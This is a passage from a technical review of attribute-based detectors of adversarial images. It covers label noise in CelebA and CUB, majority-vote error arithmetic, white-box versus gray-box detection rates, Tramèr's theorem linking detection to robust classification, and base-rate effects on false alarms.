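
The paper's abstract swaps the two error rates for the mouth. Some of the labels counted as wrong may be correct, because the audit used images cropped to the face, which could cut out a necklace that was visible in the full photograph. A separate manual check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) found that CelebA's labels were 85% accurate overall.

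One-sided errors in attribute labels are especially harmful to a detector. If 43% of the "bald" labels are wrong, an extractor trained on them may learn to report baldness in people with thin or very short hair, and the check will then contradict the classifier's correct decisions about those people. Averaging over many images of a class removes random mistakes, but not a mistake that most annotators make.

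CelebA contains 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, and the labels for high cheekbones conflict in only 343 of them, or 7%. Yet two people who independently labelled the same images disagreed about half the time. The company seems to have applied a fairly stable standard that other people do not share. A network could learn this standard and score well on held-out labels without detecting something that people generally perceive.

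The disagreements over glasses were easier to explain because in all three images the person was wearing the glasses on top of the head. A written definition would settle such cases, and Wu and colleagues wrote one for the slightly open mouth. After they corrected the labels for that attribute, a model trained on them predicted it more accurately than any previously reported model.

Outlines avoid some of this trouble, since people can agree on where a nose is even if they disagree on whether it is pointed. But an outline alone doesn't distinguish one person's nose from another's.

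### What the attributes leave out

Correct labels may still omit much of what identifies a class. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species in CUB from each image's attribute labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so the attributes are informative, but concept bottleneck models, which are given the photographs, commonly exceed 70%. The labels are noisy and record each attribute only as present or absent, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. The gap still suggests that a good classifier uses legitimate cues that the attributes leave out, perhaps body proportions or posture.

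The effect of an incomplete list depends on the check. A check that compares lists of attributes, as UnMask does, misses attacks between species that differ only in unlisted cues. A check that weakens the neurons that do not respond to listed attributes, as AmI does, can suppress legitimate evidence and produce false alarms. This may partly explain why AmI's false positive rate nearly tripled when Tao and colleagues left out the nose.

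An extractor can also compensate for missing information in a way that defeats the check. When every image of a species has the same labels, the extractor can score perfectly by recognising the species and outputting its labels, without using the individual parts. Saralajew and colleagues measured how much species information reaches the attribute scores by replacing the usual network with one in which each feature depends on a small patch of the image. The accuracy of predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the species information had come from features that draw on larger areas.

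Even with small patches, the model could score an attribute from the wrong part of the image. With class labels, it used the bird's head to score attributes of the body, wings and tail. In a concept embedding model, a variant of the concept bottleneck with richer internal representations, covering a part barely changed the scores of that part's attributes.

An extractor that infers a red belly from the shape of the head is in effect a second species classifier, and the check will miss any attack that fools both networks in the same way. A simple test before relying on such an extractor is to cover the belly and measure whether the "red belly" score falls.

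### How reading errors add up

Several unreliable attributes can together give a reliable verdict. Suppose that k attributes separate classes a and b, that the extractor misreads each with probability p, and that the check goes by the class that the majority of them fit. If the errors are independent and k is odd, the probability of a wrong verdict is

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

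where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attributes are wrong. With p = 10% and three attributes, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the verdict is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five attributes, this falls to 0.86%. On an unaltered image, a wrong verdict is a false alarm; on an attacked one, it is a missed attack.

An adversary can break both assumptions, the independence and the 10%. The table shows the effect of each.

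| Separating attributes | 10% errors, independent | 10% errors, worst dependence | 40% errors, independent | 60% errors, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15% | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16.7% | 32% | 68% |

Dependence does the most harm when errors always occur in groups just large enough to win the vote. If three attributes are each wrong on 10% of images, there are 30 errors per 100 images, and if these fall in pairs on the same images, 15 verdicts are wrong. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues found the same limit in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* when they simulated three dependent classifiers, each 90% accurate. The majority vote's accuracy could fall to 85%, below that of a single classifier. Dependence can also help, because the majority is always right if no two of the three attributes are ever wrong on the same image.

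An adversary has good reason to produce the harmful kind of error. The 10% error rate comes from images that nobody chose for their errors, but an adversary searches for one perturbation that makes three of the five readings wrong on the same image. If the readings come from one network, disturbing its shared features can change several readings at once, as in the experiments of Gulshad and colleagues.

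The formula of Mazzetto and colleagues supports the same warning. If we treat each reading as an attribute that appears in 10% of one class and 90% of the other, the gap is 0.8 and Q is 10%. If we don't know how the errors depend on each other, no rule can guarantee an error rate below that of a single attribute, however many attributes it combines.

Even this assumes that the attack leaves the average error rate at 10%. If each reading is wrong more than half the time, adding attributes makes the majority vote less accurate, as the last column shows. If an attack reverses all the readings together on 30% of images, the check misses at least those images, however many attributes it uses. The attributes therefore have to be harder to alter than the class. Testing this means comparing the smallest perturbation that changes the decision alone with the smallest that also changes enough attributes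 to match the new decision. If both are within the perturbation bound, agreement between the decision and the attributes offers little protection.

### Choosing attributes, and attributes that overlap

The NeurIPS reviewers of AmI asked how to choose the attributes for a new task. Regulations specify the shapes and colours of traffic signs, and birds have identification guides, but faces have no comparable standard. One reviewer warned that if attributes are too broad or too specific, the search might find no witnesses or only useless ones, and suggested comparing sets that ranged from small edges to measurements of facial features.

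CelebA shows why the right level of detail is hard to find. People agree almost perfectly on glasses, which do not identify anyone, and hardly at all on the shape of the nose, which might. The two considerations can be combined in one number. If the extractor misreads an attribute equally often in both directions, at rate p, the gap between two classes shrinks from |β − α| to

(1 − 2p) · |β − α|

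If the extractor misreads an attribute 45% of the time, the attribute's effective gap is only 0.1, even if it separates two people perfectly. An attribute with a gap of 0.6 and a 5% error rate is much more useful because its effective gap is 0.54. Coarser attributes are therefore preferable, as long as they still separate the classes.

Another reviewer noted that AmI's four attributes occupy separate regions of the face, and asked what would happen with glasses and beards, which overlap other attributes. AmI's search would have trouble isolating them, because a program that pastes another person's glasses onto a face also pastes the eyes behind them, and pasting a beard also pastes part of the mouth and chin. The neurons selected for glasses would then include some that respond to eyes. Outlines have a similar problem if each pixel can belong to only one part, as in Sitawarin and colleagues'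 segmenter, because pixels showing the eyes through the lenses would be labeled as glasses. Allowing several labels per pixel would solve this for outlines, but not for pasting.

Attributes can also overlap in meaning. CelebA has separate labels for goatee, moustache, sideburns, five o'clock shadow and no beard. Misreading a chin can change several of these, so they should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. In CUB, reading a red belly as rufous produces both a missing attribute and an unexpected one. With four attributes expected, this raises UnMask's distance to 0.4, whereas failing to detect the belly raises it only to 0.25. Treating belly colour as one attribute with several values would remove the double penalty.

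Glasses might be more useful for deciding which other attributes to trust. When the extractor finds them, the check could give less weight to the eyes. But the eyes are two of AmI's four attributes, so an attacker who wears patterned glasses would then also reduce the weight of half the attributes.

### When someone has really changed the attributes

In the attacks discussed so far, the image still shows the attributes of its true class. Someone who edits a face can change the attributes themselves, and attribute labels make this easier because they can be used to train image generators, a use that Wu and colleagues list. Suppose someone edits a photograph of Isla Fisher to give her A.J. Buckley's eyes, nose and mouth, and a person would also take the result for Buckley. The network classifies the image as Buckley, the attributes are Buckley's, and the check correctly finds that they agree.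 The image is not an adversarial input in the usual sense, because the classifier labels it as a person would, but it is still false evidence of who was photographed.

A partial edit, which changes only some of the attributes, can get past the check. If five attributes separate Fisher from Buckley and the check uses a majority rule, changing three is enough to satisfy it. People who know Fisher may still recognise her from the other two, or from her hair and the proportions of her face, which are not on the list. If they do, and the network classifies the photograph as Buckley, the photograph is an adversarial input that the check accepts. An attribute list that omits more of the features people use to recognise a face allows more of these edits.

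People's attributes also change for innocent reasons. Someone who shaves off a beard no longer matches a row that lists one, so the check may flag a genuine photograph that the network identified correctly. Distinguishing such a change from an attempt to deceive requires evidence from outside the picture, such as a signature the camera attaches to the file or a second photograph taken under supervision.

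## What detection rates mean against an informed adversary

AmI's 94% and UnMask's 96.75% detection rates are averages over attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An adversary who knows about the check needs only one input that the classifier gets wrong and the check accepts, and a gray-box rate doesn't show whether such an input exists.

Suppose each of 100 photographs has a million adversarial inputs within the perturbation bound, and a detector flags 94% of each photograph's inputs. An adversary who ignores the detector in effect picks one input per photograph at random, so the detector flags about 94 of the 100 attacks. But 60,000 inputs per photograph get past the detector, and an adversary who can find them reduces the detection rate to 0%. Now suppose another detector flags all million inputs for 94 photographs and none for the other six. Both detectors would score about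 94% in a gray-box test, but the second would also score 94% in a white-box test.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directed a separate attack at each of four standard detectors that do not use attributes, two based on the classifier's outputs and two on its internal activations. With an L∞ bound of 8 brightness levels and a false positive rate of 5%, the detectors caught between 0% and 2.4% of attacked images across three image collections, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would catch. The AUC was below 0.4 in every case, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the detectors tended to score attacked images as more normal than real photographs.

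Their own detector adds a second network, the verifier, and they trained it on attacks aimed at both networks. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer a low probability. It caught 39% to 47% of attacks that targeted it directly, at the same false positive rate. Under an L₂ bound of 3, it caught 62% on STL-10 but less than 3% on the other two datasets. Image size may explain the difference. STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels wide and the others 32. At those sizes, the same bound allows a typical change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, of about 5 on STL-10 and 14 on the others.

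### When it is hard to change the class and the attributes together

Freitas and colleagues argue that having to change the extracted attributes as well as the predicted class makes the adversary's task much harder. The check cannot make it easier, because the permitted changes that produce a wrong class with matching attributes are a subset of those that produce a wrong class. How much smaller this subset is depends on the extractor and the classes.

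The argument holds if a separate extractor reads the attributes correctly after every permitted change and those attributes rule out every wrong class. B is then empty, so knowing about the check does not help the adversary. If this is true of 70% of photographs, the white-box detection rate on those photographs is 100%, however easy the classifier is to fool.

UnMask and KEMLP both use separate extractors, but neither has shown that its extractors are this robust. Strong perturbations disrupted the extractors in both, even when aimed only at the classifier. Separate weights are not enough for robustness either. Vashagh and Razavi-Far started their verifier as a copy of the classifier. When they did not train it on attacks, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 and 99.8% of attacks got past it. An extractor trained on different data for a different task should share fewer weaknesses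 with the classifier than a copy does, but how many it shares has to be tested.

The argument fails when the class and the attributes come from the same features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, describe a detector of this kind. A CLIP-style model turns the image into a vector z and compares it with two sets of texts. One set names the classes, and the other consists of general descriptions that do not depend on them:

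class scores = ρ·U·z,  description scores = T·z

U and T hold the text vectors, and ρ is a constant. A small network then checks the description scores for unusual patterns. As with a concept bottleneck, if an altered image of a ship and an ordinary image of a truck have the same z, no test on the scores can tell them apart. The detector also measures how z changes when the image is slightly transformed, and that change could still differ between the two images. The main attacks target only the class scores, so they are gray-box attacks on the detector. The researchers examine detector-aware attacks separately.

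Even with a perfect extractor, classes that share most of their parts, such as buses and cars in UnMask's table, remain a problem. The adversary does not have to change every part even when the classes are dissimilar, because the check accepts any distance below its threshold. Attacks on part-based classifiers have changed an object's predicted class and parts together, and rule-based rejection caught far fewer errors when the adversary knew the classifier and the rules.

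### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

If no permitted change to an input could make the extractor output the wrong attributes, looking up its output in the class-attribute table would give the right class. The extractor and table would together form a robust classifier for any classes with different attributes. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a similar result for detectors of every kind.

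Let D be a classifier together with its detector, so that D either names a class or rejects the image. D is robust at distance ε on a photograph x if it names the right class for x itself and, for every image within ε of x, either names the right class or rejects. The theorem states:

*If D is robust at distance ε on a share r of photographs, one can construct a classifier C, which never rejects, that is right on every image within ε/2 of the original for at least the same share r.*

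C works as follows:

1. It runs D on the image and, if D names a class, gives that class as its answer.
2. If D rejects the image, C searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that D accepts, and answers with the class that D names for that one.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose D is robust at 8 brightness levels on a photograph of a cat, and an adversary changes the photograph by up to 4. If D accepts the altered image, it names the right class, because 4 is less than 8. If D rejects it, the search within 4 levels of the altered image always finds an image D accepts, since the original photograph is in that range. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, where D never accepts a wrong class, so the answer is still "cat". The bound is halved from 8 to 4 because the search can move up to 4 levels further from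 the original than the attack did.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits either 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The search makes C impractical. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by up to 4 levels in either direction gives 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images. Nobody knows an efficient way to search them when D is a neural network. But C needs no training data beyond what D used, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images and still do much worse on attacked test images. Tramèr leaves open whether unlimited computation would make classifiers much more robust. If it did, the theorem would be a weaker reason to doubt a detector.

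Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This again requires an intractable search, and it lowers accuracy because the detector also rejects unaltered photographs on which the classifier is not robust. Defences with mathematical guarantees come close to the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier that Tramèr cites has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4 levels, and the best detector has 37% at 8 levels.

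### What a claimed detection rate implies

The theorem makes it possible to compare a detector's claim with the record of robust classifiers. From published error rates, Tramèr estimates the share of photographs on which a detector claims to be robust as at least

r ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. Feature squeezing, for example, implied at least 67% accuracy on ImageNet under an L₂ bound of 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. The noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions. It implied 66% accuracy, below the best classifier's 79%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered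 all attacks.

At its headline setting, UnMask missed 3.25% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.66% of unaltered images, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was about 3%. The same estimate therefore gives r ≥ 84% at an L₂ bound of 300, which implies a classifier with 84% accuracy at a bound of 150. Such a classifier would not be a breakthrough, since adversarially trained classifiers in the same paper were about 86% accurate at a bound of 300.

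The claim is harder to believe for stronger attacks. Freitas and colleagues report an AUC for MI-FGSM at 16 levels that is almost as high as at the headline setting. If the error rates were also similar, UnMask would imply a classifier with roughly 80% accuracy at 8 levels. The paper's adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 22% at 8 levels, but it is a weak benchmark because it was trained on changes of only 4 levels. A white-box test could settle whether UnMask is that robust.

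AmI's claim is difficult to check this way because Tao and colleagues did not initially state a perturbation bound. Carlini reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% at the bound they later gave. The theorem also does not cover the patches and glasses in AmI's tests or the stickers in KEMLP's. It applies only to distance measures in which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their separate sizes, and the usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property.

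### How many alarms are real

Even if a detection rate held against every adversary, it would not be the share of alarms that are real. That share also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

AmI's published detection rate is d = 94%, and its false positive rate is f = 9.91%. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a million photographs include 1,000 adversarial ones, and the detector flags 940 of them. It also flags 99,001 of the 999,000 unaltered ones. Only 940 of the 99,941 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. A perfect detection rate would raise this to just 1.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from unaltered photographs.

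For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms must be as common as true ones, so (1 − π)f = πd. This gives f = 0.00094/0.999, or about 0.094%. The detector could then wrongly flag only about one in 1,060 unaltered photographs, whereas AmI flagged 105 times as many.

| Adversarial inputs | Alarms that are real at f = 9.91% | False positive rate at which half are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 94% |
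| 1 in 10 | 51% | 10.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 0.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.94% | 0.094% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.0094% |

The first row is the mix that Freitas and colleagues used in their detection tests. With that mix, a false positive rate near 10% does little harm.

Lowering the false positive rate usually means missing more attacks. Reducing it from 5% to 1% cut the detection rate of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier on CIFAR-10 from 39% to 22% under a direct attack. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the share of alarms that were correct would rise from 0.8% to 2.1%, but the verifier would miss nearly four attacks in five.

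Measuring a very low false-alarm rate also takes many images. If a detector raises no false alarms on n unaltered photographs, one can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.094% therefore takes about 3,200 photographs with no false alarms. AmI's largest test of unaltered photographs used 1,000.

### What a sound evaluation reports

A reader needs five things to judge a detector based on attributes:

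- a threat model
- a white-box test of the classifier and the detector together
- false positive rates on clean inputs from sources other than the development data
- settings that the researchers fixed before testing
- a control that keeps the rest of the method but removes the attributes

A white-box test is reliable only if its attack is strong. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that many robustness tests create a false sense of security by using mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions so that researchers can choose a reliable one. When testing their verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that every attacked image stayed within its bound and reported that at least 96% of the attacks produced the intended wrong class.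 In *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of how to transfer detectors between networks, they used four detector-aware attacks and gave every method the same test images and random starting points.

Researchers also have to make clear which attacks a detector was trained on. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that examines a graph of the network's computation. In one test, the detector is trained on several types of attack and tested on the same types. The paper does not call that result "attack-agnostic". In a separate test, the detector is trained only on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, whose makers cannot see inside the classifier, and then trained on black-box attacks and tested on white-box ones.

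Fixing the settings in advance requires separate data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far divided the labelled training images into four parts, reserved one for setting the thresholds, and kept the official test images for the final test. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and got between 5.1% and 5.6%. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the rate could be further from the target with a different camera or different lighting.

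Their results also show why a control matters. The verifier's training used "activation signatures", patterns of activations typical of each class, to make the training attacks harder to recognise. Without the signatures, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and the share of attacks that got past it fell from 57% to 51%. The signatures mainly helped accuracy on unaltered images. Chang and colleagues ran a similar control when they tested ConceptLens with the class name alone.

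The table compares the verifier with four systems that use attributes or rules.

| System | Threat model | White-box test | Clean inputs from other sources | Settings fixed before testing | Control without attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | no | no | yes, 1,000 CelebA images | yes, on 100 separate photographs | no, only single attributes removed |
| UnMask | yes, gray-box | no | yes, Flickr images | no, rate read from the test curve | no |
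| KEMLP | yes | partly, through a network that imitates the system | no | partly, best setting for each attack and one common setting | no, baselines had no extra networks |
| Rule-based rejection | yes | yes | no | yes, threshold from validation images | partly, with missing and false rules |
| Verifier | yes | yes | no | yes, on separate calibration images | uses no attributes, but tested without signatures |

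A "yes" means that the researchers reported the item, not that the result was good or that others could reproduce it. For example, Tao and colleagues report fixing AmI's settings in advance, but Ma and Ye could not reproduce the published rates with those settings. None of the four attribute systems has a full control, such as AmI with random neurons in place of the witnesses, or KEMLP with eighteen extra networks that recognise whole signs instead of borders and symbols. Without such a control, even a good white-box result would not show whether the detection depended on the attributes.
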